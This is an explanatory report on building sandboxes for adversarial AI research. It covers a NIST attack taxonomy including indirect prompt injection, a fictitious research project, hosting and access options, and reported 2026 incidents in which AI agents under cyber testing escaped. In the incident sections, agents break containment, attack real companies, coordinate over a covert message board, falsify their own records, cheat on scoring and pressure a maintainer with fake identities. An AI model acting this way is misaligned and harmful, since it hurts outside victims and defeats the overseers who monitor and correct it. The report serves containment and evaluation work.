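# Sandboxes for adversarial AI research: access, ethical review and national-security assessment

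## What the sandbox is for and what it has to contain

In adversarial AI research, researchers attack an AI system to find and understand its weaknesses. The work resembles penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own network, and it carries the same hazard, since a successful attack can do real harm no matter who carries it out. Researchers therefore do the riskier work in a sandbox, an isolated and monitored environment where they can attack or test an AI system with limited consequences outside.

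### What adversarial researchers study

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s taxonomy of attacks, classifies them by the kind of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four families from the taxonomy cover most of what a sandbox has to accommodate.

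**Altered inputs.** The attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself, which the taxonomy calls evasion. A change too slight for a person to notice can make the model assign the input to a class the attacker has chosen. Researchers have misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. Real attackers often use simpler methods. One research team found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any elaborate computation.

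**Poisoned training data.** This attack happens earlier, while the model is learning. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter, which learned from incoming mail, so that later malicious messages would get through. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning in which the model learns to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a small patch on an image. Ordinary tests without the trigger may not reveal the problem.

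**Extraction of data or models.** An attacker can query a finished model to try to establish whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, confirming that the record was included reveals the person's diagnosis. Other attackers try to infer the model's architecture or parameters from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers cannot obtain an exact copy and that even a functional equivalent is computationally hard to obtain in general, but partial knowledge already helps, because the strongest attacks depend on knowing the model's internals.

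**Instructions hidden in what an agent reads.** An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as running code or using a network, over many steps. Language models receive instructions and other text through the same channel, so a third party who controls a web page or file can plant instructions in it. The taxonomy's term for this is indirect prompt injection. For example, a model built into an email program might read a message containing hidden instructions and forward private mail to the attacker. The user has done nothing wrong and is usually the victim.

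Researchers need to attack these systems because analysis on paper is not enough to show that they are secure. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can sometimes give. Developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and many have later failed. One team got round 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically against them. A sandbox therefore has to permit determined attempts to break a defence, because mild attacks alone will produce reassuring results of little value.

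### An invented project and its four parties

In a fictitious example, a university team of four, one of them a foreign national, wants to find out whether instructions hidden in web pages and files can make a company's unreleased agent misuse its tools. The team asks for a version of the agent that refuses fewer requests and plans 2,000 runs over twelve weeks.

Testers ask for reduced safeguards, meaning a model version whose refusals or filters are weakened or off, so that they can see its full capability. Suppose the agent reads a web page with a hidden order to delete files, and deletes nothing. It may have treated the order as mere text on a page, or it may have taken the order as genuine and refused to delete the files, in which case a politer order might have succeeded. With refusals at full strength, the two cases can look alike in the logs. However, a model with reduced safeguards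 can do more damage if something goes wrong.

Four parties have a hand in such a project:

- The host runs the sandbox and answers for what happens in it.
- The model owner is the company or institution whose model the researchers want to test and whose consent they need.
- The researchers design the attacks and carry them out.
- The reviewers judge the national-security and ethical consequences before the work starts, and what may appear in print at the end.

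One organization can hold two of these roles. A company that tests its own model on its own machines is both host and model owner, and has an obvious incentive to limit disclosure of bad results. The people who would be harmed by an escape hold none of the roles, so the host and the reviewers have to look after their interests.

### The eight parts of a sandbox

"Sandbox" is a loose word. Programmers use it for a restricted space in which untrusted software runs, and AI researchers also apply it to simulators and supervised trials. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a stricter definition: a controlled environment, fitted with instruments, for testing AI systems at bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. They write it as a list of eight parts,

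S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R),

and the invented project needs something definite under each letter.

| Part | What it covers | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| U, system under test | The AI system that the researchers attack | The company's unreleased agent with reduced refusals, and the software that connects it to its tools |
| E, environment | The world the system acts in | A mock office with copied web pages, invented files, a mail server and dummy accounts |
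| B, boundary | What separates the inside from the outside | Separate machines with no route to the internet, narrow tool permissions, a list of admitted people |
| C, inputs | Everything the researchers can vary | The user's task, the tools on offer, and the wording, position and disguise of the hidden instruction |
| M, monitoring | What the host and the team can observe | Records of each page and file the agent reads, each tool call and all network traffic |
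| I, intervention | Ways to stop or change a run | An automatic stop at any forbidden address or tool, and staff who can end a run and cancel credentials |
| A, evidence | What remains for later review | Model and software versions, all inputs and logs, the approvals, and the failed or interrupted runs |
| R, residual risk | What the controls leave open | Unknown flaws in the isolating software, and kinds of hidden instruction that nobody tried |

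Some of these entries interact. Two thousand runs in twelve weeks come to about 33 per working day, too many for four people to follow closely as they happen, so entries M and I have to work largely without them. The runs are also only a sample of C. If the team hides its instructions in web pages and text files, it learns nothing about calendar invitations, and it has to state this limit in the write-up.

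The evidence needs protection from the agent as well as from outsiders. Singh and colleagues distinguish a breach of containment, in which harm gets out, from corruption of the evidence, in which the experiment yields a false result. An agent that can write to its own log could corrupt the evidence without attempting a breach, so the log belongs on a machine the agent cannot reach. Singh and colleagues also ask for proof that each control was active during the run, since a network diagram from the planning stage shows only the intended setup.

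The definition excludes an unlogged laptop with its network cable pulled out, which produces no evidence, and a carefully logged agent on the open internet, which has no boundary. But the framework is a checklist, and having all eight parts does not prove that a sandbox will contain what is tested in it. Singh and colleagues report no new experiments and focus mainly on robots and industrial machinery, though one of their four worked examples is a tool-using agent. In that example, they find that success with mock tools supports no claim of safety on real accounts, because under their rule a claim can be no stronger than its weakest necessary evidence.

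### Benchmarks, cyber ranges and regulatory sandboxes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. AgentDojo, for instance, measures how readily agents follow malicious instructions in the data their tools return. The invented team could run it inside the sandbox in its first week to get a useful baseline. The score would cover only the attacks in the set, so it would not show how well one agent resists four people who spend twelve weeks adapting their attacks to it.

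A cyber range comes closer. It is a contained network for practising attack and defence that records its traffic, and a host that already has one has much of what it needs for B and M. The recordings show where data went but not, by themselves, which sentence on which page triggered the agent's behaviour. A range built for training security staff may also lack arrangements for protecting another company's unreleased model. An AI sandbox adds a way to trace the trigger, protection for the model, the approvals, and a record of who decided what.

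The worst confusion is with the regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement with the same name. An authority lets a company try out a product on a limited scale under supervision, sometimes with certain legal duties relaxed, and learns about the technology in the process. Article 57 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires such sandboxes across the member states and lets states provide them jointly. Participants follow an agreed plan and receive documents, including an exit report.

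A place in an EU regulatory sandbox would not technically isolate the invented project, whose agent could still reach the internet unless someone built a barrier. Singh and colleagues say the typical error is to mistake participation for technical validation or certification. Under the Act, high-risk systems subject to conformity assessment must still undergo it. They also see a risk that applicants will seek out the country with the least demanding interpretation, though they say evidence from national practice is still needed. It is also an error to assume that a laboratory, even a perfectly sealed one, exempts its users from data-protection law or the terms of a contract. A project may well need both kinds of sandbox, and should then budget for both.

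### The three things that can get out

Actions against outsiders, the model or its secrets, and dangerous findings can each leave a sandbox and do harm. They leave by different routes.

*Actions against outsiders* happen through a network connection or a live account. The invented agent might obey a planted instruction, find a forgotten route to the internet and attack a real server. Agents under test did reach outside systems in 2026. The safeguards are mostly technical and have to work at machine speed. Singh and colleagues list filters on outgoing traffic, tools with narrow permissions, short-lived credentials, and the ability to kill a job and cancel its access. The mock office also helps because it gives the agent no real passwords to misuse.

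*The model or its secrets* can leave over the same connection if somebody copies the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They can also leave through ordinary research, because the team is allowed to question the agent and must see its answers, and extraction attacks work from those answers. A filter on outgoing traffic doesn't stop someone who is entitled to the output. The host and the model owner therefore have to limit the depth of access (how much of the model a researcher can reach, from questions and answers only to the weights themselves), the number of queries, and what appears in logs and on screens. Vassilev and colleagues caution that a motivated and well-resourced attacker can get round query limits and the detection of suspicious queries, so security also depends partly on who is given access and what agreements they sign.

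*Dangerous findings* can leave the sandbox in a paper, a talk or somebody's memory. By the end of twelve weeks the four researchers may know a reliable way to hijack agents, and a firewall can't stop them from sharing it. Singh and colleagues list ten classes of threat, which run from sandbox escape and theft to tampering, leaked personal data and overclaiming, but they do not include this one, so a host that relied only on their list would miss it. Deciding what to publish, when and in how much detail reduces the risk. This usually takes the form of coordinated disclosure, in which the researchers tell the owner of the flawed system first and publish after an agreed time for repair.

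A strong safeguard against one risk does not make up for a weak safeguard against another. Even if a host isolates the sandbox from all networks and secures the model weights, the team could still leave with a working attack on products already on sale. Publication review does not stop an agent that is already scanning someone's server. Safeguards can also conflict. Complete logs are the best protection against unnoticed actions, but they collect the model's secrets and the most successful attacks in one place, which then needs its own protection.

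### Dual use and uplift

Reviewers who have to decide about findings will come across the term "dual use", which means that the same knowledge or tool is useful for both protection and harm. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of open-source tools that poison images. The tools are meant to help artists protect the copyright in their work, but someone with malicious intent could use them to damage the data that image models learn from.

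Nearly everything in adversarial research is dual use in this sense, so reviewers can decide very little from the label alone. A more useful measure is uplift, the help that a finding or tool gives an attacker beyond what is already public. To judge uplift, reviewers have to know what is already public.

Much about hidden instructions is already public. The NIST taxonomy describes instructions placed in parts of a page that no reader sees, instructions spread over several pages, encoded instructions, automated search for effective wordings, and an email that would make a mail assistant send copies of it to everyone in the address book. If the invented team reported that the agent obeyed hidden instructions in some share of its runs, an attacker would therefore learn little except that this agent is worth trying. An attacker would gain much more from a program that produces working instructions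 on demand against this agent and competing products, at least until the owners fixed the flaw.

The team needs more than one agent in the sandbox to test whether an attack on one works on others. Vassilev and colleagues describe altered inputs that researchers built on one model and then used successfully against another, and researchers are still studying why this happens. Hidden instructions may or may not transfer in the same way. Until someone has checked, reviewers should not assume that a flaw in an unreleased agent endangers only that agent.

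## How AI test environments failed in 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during tests. The cases below all come from cybersecurity tests, in which testers ask an agent to break into a computer system, often with reduced safeguards. At OpenAI, the agents broke through the sandbox's boundary. At Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several AI companies, a setup mistake had left the boundary open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had deliberately given its agents internet access, and some of them misused it. Each cause calls for a different safeguard.

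### OpenAI: agents broke the boundary

Between 11 and 13 July, agents from OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to communicate with each other, but they could install software through a shared internal service. They used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and they also used it as a message board.

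According to a technical report that OpenAI published at the same time, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also misused an account at an unnamed company and an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had put online. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator rights over a research cluster, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

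OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

- **26 May:** Agents in a training run reach the internet. Around this time an internal team notices some of the activity.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advise that the run need not stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the software service. They take it offline and repair it, and cyber tests resume on 7 July.
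- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again.
- **11 July:** The break-in at Hugging Face begins.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it.
- **19 July:** A new alert starts an investigation at OpenAI, which connects the activity to Hugging Face the next day and says so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible nine days after the break-in began. The victim had gone public four days before that discovery, and the first unintended internet access had happened eight weeks before it.

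Outside researchers have checked part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents that OpenAI launched on ExploitGym from 8 July in the tens of thousands. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700, at most a few per cent of the total, joined the attack. Two of the three researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the early alerts, so that part of the account comes only from OpenAI.

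Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some small part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Singh and colleagues distinguish this corruption of evidence from a breach of containment, but both happened in the same experiment here. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its monitors use.

Impossible tasks drove much of the behaviour. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they assumed the scoring program would also check how they got it. It did not, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

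Checking the sandbox before the run would probably not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had tested and validated it and the flaws were new. A boundary that agents can break needs further barriers behind it without the same weakness. The host also has to be willing to stop a run at the first serious alert. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of agents' written reasoning for these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it was running in August, which it had improved using the incident, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

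### Irregular: a mistake left the boundary open

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open without either company knowing.

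In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. The four incidents, by model, were:

- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into third-party systems in January after it had been unable to abort its task.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, took credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The later assessment adds that it deleted records.
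- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

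The earliest incident in the July review dated from April, but Anthropic identified the incidents only on 24 July, the day after it began looking. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published had noticed nothing. Staff found the January incident only in August, when they were collecting transcripts for METR and discovered a set that the original search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no further case of similar severity.

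Anthropic also now considers its July account of the cause too lenient. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since Claude had been misinformed about its surroundings. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The open connection let the agents out, but a host cannot rely on an agent to notice the mistake and stop.

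Models from three other companies also got out of tests at Irregular. The evidence for these cases, which comes from statements to the press and news reports, is thinner than Anthropic's.

- **OpenAI** acknowledged a case separate from the Hugging Face attack. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that a misconfiguration let one of its models compromise a website that shared its name with the fictional target.
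- **Meta** confirmed that one of its models had received internet access by mistake and had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it made changes to the victim's internal systems, but this detail comes from unnamed sources quoted by Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.
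- **Google** confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to a press report that Willison (2026) quotes.

The contractor Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few interactions. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular also insisted this was not a sandbox escape. That describes the cause fairly, since the agents had no barrier to break, but it makes no difference to the companies they attacked. While Irregular's audit was still under way, a critic quoted by The Record objected that an outside reader could not falsify anything in its post. Nobody can calculate a rate from "a few interactions" because the post does not give the total number.

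Checking for an open boundary takes little effort compared with adding barriers. Before each series of runs, someone tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and records the result. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that would have helped, along with live monitoring and instructions that state which systems the agent may attack. Singh and colleagues address the same weakness by calling for proof that each control was active during the run. The contract should also name who performs the check, because Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other on this point. The host should make sure that no real company shares a name with a fictional target, as two of the victims did.

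### AISI: agents misused access they had

AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this from the misconfiguration at the third-party evaluator.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, but the agents could use the open internet to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions.

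In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI also found that the agent had sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read them. The invented university team wants to study hidden instructions like these, which the agent came up with unprompted while under test. One agent left accounts and notes online, and later agents found and reused them. AISI's investigation has not identified any resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

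The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended all runs and isolated the machines. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself. The first action came four days after OpenAI made its own incident public. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

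In all, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2% of runs. They were very unevenly spread:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The percentages are less precise than they look. A single agent took most of the actions in one long line of activity, and the runs were not independent because later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence, since even if those 44 runs had been independent, they would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

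The design of the test contributed to the agents' behavior. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The agents had also not been told to leave real people alone. But faulty tasks are only part of the explanation, because AISI notes that some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

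No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, so stronger isolation would not have helped. When testers deliberately grant internet access, they have to limit it to the destinations the task requires, write down what the agent may do there, and monitor the connection during the run. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time. The invented team would have difficulty doing so, because its mock office contains copies of web pages and the host can install any software the agent needs before the runs begin.

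### Why the rates cannot be compared

Six runs in 141,006 is 0.004%, or about one in 23,500. This figure and AISI's 8.2% measure different things, so the roughly 1,900-fold difference between them does not show that agents misbehaved that much more often at AISI than at Anthropic.

| | What it counts | Out of | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 10 runs with any action outside the permitted scope, including failed attempts | 122 runs on one challenge | Open in every run, on purpose |
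| Anthropic | 6 runs in which the model broke into a real organisation's systems | 141,006 runs of many kinds | Possible in principle, open by mistake in some |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | Tens of thousands of agents | None intended |

Anthropic counted successful break-ins. By that standard AISI might have counted no runs, since its most serious cases were failed attempts. The denominators differ even more. All 122 of AISI's agents could reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which Claude might have had internet access. Runs without a working connection cannot produce an incident, but they still lower the rate. To get a figure comparable with AISI's, Anthropic would have to divide by the number of runs that had a working connection.

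The thoroughness of the search also matters. AISI's staff could combine automated scanning with expert reading for 122 runs. Nobody can read 141,006 transcripts, and Anthropic's automated search missed a set of runs with internet access. The fourth incident came from that set, so a rate of seven in 141,006 would also be wrong. OpenAI's agents recruited each other over the message board, so 700 agents that joined one attack are closer to one event than to 700.

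### The pauses in testing that followed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, as soon as it saw transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the incidents the next day. AISI ended all related evaluations on 28 July and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

OpenAI began ending ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the evaluation entirely the next day. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI described the work on new safeguards as a significant cost and a delay to its research.

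A pause also affects people who had nothing to do with the incident. Anthropic and AISI stopped harmless tests along with dangerous ones because at first they could not tell them apart. The invented team has only twelve weeks, and it could lose a third of its runs if somebody else's accident halts work for a few weeks. It should agree with the host beforehand on whether lost time will be made up. It also needs to know how to shut down every copy of its agent, because doing this at OpenAI took longer than staff first thought.

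### What kinds of research the incidents apply to

The agents in these incidents were among the most capable in existence, and they had been told to attack something and given a great deal of time. Anthropic says its runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and OpenAI found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had used extremely large amounts of reasoning. An image classifier has no tools, so researchers who attack one learn almost nothing about their own risks from these incidents, and a host that required AISI's new network controls of them would be wasting money. The same is largely true of small language models that cannot carry out a long series of steps.

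The incidents also do not show how often such behaviour occurs in everyday use. Anthropic considers it unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI sees no clear sign of it outside testing, but both organisations are judging their own tests or products. There are probably more cases than those known. Anthropic found its incidents only because it went back and looked for them, and the first victims it contacted had not noticed anything. If a laboratory has never searched its records, its lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that its sandbox contained its models.

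The invented project falls between a cyber test and a classifier study. Its agent is a capable model with tools and reduced refusals, so the host should check the boundary as carefully as for a cyber test. The user's tasks are ordinary office work, which gives the agent less reason to look for a way out. But some of the hidden instructions will be to misuse its tools, and an agent that obeys them is doing something close to what the cyber agents did. AISI's 8.2% rate can't be used to predict the number of incidents in this project, so the team will have to measure its own rate, and should run a small batch before attempting all 2,000 runs.

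## Choosing the host and the depth of access to the model

The hypothetical team of four now needs an institution to agree to host the project and the company to decide how much access the team can have to its unreleased agent. These decisions affect each other, because a company that would never send its model's weights to a university may still let that university query the model over a private connection.

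### Four kinds of host

A security agency, a civilian testing institute, the model owner or a university could run the sandbox. The entries in this table are general judgements about each kind of host, and a particular host may do better or worse.

| Host | Independence from the model owner | Secrecy | Expertise | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency | High, but the agency may want to keep a flaw for its own use | Very strong, with limits on entry and publication | Attack, defence and foreign threats | Taxpayers, perhaps with a fee |
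| Civilian testing institute | High in law, lower in practice because the owner can withhold the model | Strong | Tests of many companies' models | Taxpayers |
| Model owner | Low | Strong, but the owner also controls what outsiders learn | The model itself | The company, in staff time and computing |
| University or shared research facility | High | Usually the weakest | Research methods, with less practice in guarding secrets | Research grants, with free access from the owner |

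The model's owner knows the system best and can host the tests without handing the model to anyone else. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) accept that developers see more of their own systems than outsiders can, but warn that the pace and commercial pressure of the work can leave developers with blind spots. An owner that hosts the tests also controls the record, just as OpenAI could redact parts of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

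A security agency has no product to protect, but if it breaks into foreign computers, a flaw in a widely used AI agent is valuable to it until the company repairs the flaw. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill now before Congress, has a section on reviewing AI flaws in this way. A team that wants its flaw repaired should ask how the agency decides on disclosure before signing anything.

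Civilian institutes have neither a product nor a spying mission. The two that matter most here are AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. However, they are less separate from the security agencies than they used to be. Hurel and colleagues report that CAISI's mandate shifted towards national security in 2025 and now includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, evaluators outside government are also moving towards national security and develop their methods alongside the national institutes.

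A university has the strongest interest in publishing, but it is also the hardest place to keep a secret. Students and visitors come and go, and few departments have ever had to guard something a foreign intelligence service would want. A research facility shared by several universities, with permanent staff running the machines, reduces this weakness while keeping a university's independence.

A host has to pay for computing, security staff and somebody on call while the agent is running. The model's owner has work to do even when somebody else is the host. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that company staff have to set up the safeguards for outside access, and that those with the right experience may not have the time. They suggest standard terms to shorten negotiations, and one liaison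 officer for each evaluation.

### The test bed that Congress dropped

In June 2024, a bill in the US Congress would have created a host for just this sort of project. Section 505 of the proposed Intelligence Authorization Act for 2025 required the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive US government networks, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. An archive of AI legislation keeps an unofficial copy of the text as AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024). The first function on the centre's list was a research test bed for private and academic researchers. The invented project would have gone through it like this:

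1. The company decides whether to provide its agent. Section 505 gave the NSA no power to compel it, though the director could offer incentives, including contractual ones.
2. The NSA provides the secure environment and pays part of the cost. Other federal agencies that use the test bed have to cover their own costs.
3. The director of the NSA sets the terms of use for researchers.
4. The team publishes its results, except where a restriction is necessary to protect classified information or proprietary information about the company's model.

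The limit on publication could be broader than it looks, because the text does not define "proprietary". The wording of the agent's internal instructions would surely qualify. The company might say the same of a finding that its agent obeys hidden orders in one run out of ten, since that is also non-public information about its model. If the NSA's terms allowed this, the company could block publication of the project's main result. A team that applies to any host with a similar clause should therefore have the contract state that failure rates and general descriptions of attacks are not proprietary.

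Congress passed a shorter version. Section 6504 of Public Law 118-159, in U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), establishes the centre but omits the test bed and the centre's duty to coordinate with NIST's AI institute. The centre's remaining functions are providing guidance against attacks on AI systems, promoting secure AI in national-security systems and the defence industry, and any other function the director considers appropriate. The NSA could open a test bed under this last provision, but it does not have to. The director may also close the centre three years after enactment, provided Congress receives a report with the reasons at least six months beforehand.

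The Senate's intelligence committee then put the test bed into its bill for 2027, S. 4615. Section 704 would add it to the functions of the existing centre:

| | Section 505 (2024) | Section 6504 (enacted) | Section 704 of S. 4615 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed, now defunct | Law | Reported by the committee on 20 May 2026 |
| Test bed for outside researchers | Yes, subsidised | None | Yes, subsidised, with testing before release |
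| Owner's consent | Necessary | No provision | Necessary |
| Limits on publication | Only for classified or proprietary information | No provision | Same as section 505 |
| Reason for owners to take part | Possible contractual incentives | No provision | Security guidance from the NSA, based on the tests |
| Closure of the centre | No provision | Possible after three years | Unchanged |

The 2027 U.S. Senate bill has a drafting error in the sentence that creates the test bed, "pre-deployment testing of to proprietary third-party models", which leaves it unclear whether models already on sale would qualify. The invented agent is unreleased, so it would qualify on either reading. The bill also directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under Executive Order 14110, as section 505 did, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the NSA might have to find computing resources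 elsewhere.

Section 708 of the same bill contains a separate plan for sandbox demonstrations with advanced models. Subject to funding, the intelligence agencies' research agency would run them to find weaknesses in intelligence systems. The section does not give outside researchers a right of access.

The 2025 Act does not require the NSA to run a test bed. The NSA would have that duty only if both chambers passed section 704 and the president signed it. There is also no public sign that a test bed is operating. The centre has been renamed, and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* lists its aims as countering vulnerabilities, building partnerships with industry and experts, and promoting good security practice. None of these aims includes offering machines or models to outside researchers. The invented team could write to the centre, but it should not plan twelve weeks of work around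 a facility that may not exist.

### Access by agreement: CAISI, AISI and AI Forge

The civilian institutes already get access to unreleased models. CAISI has voluntary agreements with five companies, and AISI's access is voluntary too. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025. Because access is voluntary, companies have a good deal of influence over what the institutes see and for how long.

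Both institutes have sometimes had deep access that ordinary customers do not get. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given them several versions of their safety filters to attack, along with details of how the filters were built, their known weaknesses and the scores they assigned.

Time for outside testing has been scarcer. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than that. The invented team is asking for twelve weeks, or 60 business days.

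An agreement between CAISI and a company covers tests by CAISI, so a university team would still have to join CAISI's work as a partner or persuade the company separately. Signatories to the European code commit to giving outside evaluators adequate access, but the code doesn't entitle any particular team to it. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of an expert meeting in May 2026, describes access as still fragmented and largely dependent on private companies.

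The US research programme AI Forge may offer another route to access. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds US military research, developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of American university research outside medicine, and works closely with CAISI on it. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced the programme on 1 June. The three research themes in DARPA's *AI Forge* overview are adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand deliberate attack), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and AI control.

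For a university team, the attraction is DARPA's (2026) plan to give university researchers computing power and models on the scale that the leading companies use. The announcement came with a request for information, the stage at which an agency asks possible participants for their views, so it offered no places in June. Granted AI, a grants firm and not a very strong source, describes a university-only programme in which participants must share their intellectual property as open source. If that is right, the programme would suit work on general methods for attacking and defending agents much better than secret tests of one company's unreleased product.

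### What each depth of access reveals and exposes

Evaluators usually distinguish three depths of access. Black-box access lets them only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals or some ability to change them, and white-box access gives full access to the model. These labels are too coarse for a contract, so the next table divides access more finely. Its contents come mainly from Charnock and colleagues, with some of the risks from Hurel and colleagues.

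| Depth | What the researchers get | What they can find | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Obvious weaknesses and some ways round the safeguards | Enough answers, in large numbers, to train an imitation |
| Reduced safeguards | A version that seldom refuses, or filters they can switch off | Whether the model cannot do something or merely declines to | A tool that a dishonest tester could use for a real attack |
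| Internal signals | The probability of each possible next word, or some of the model's internal activity | Rare behaviour with fewer runs, and some behaviour that questions miss | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further on chosen examples | Abilities that earlier training has suppressed | Methods for removing safeguards, and a changed model |
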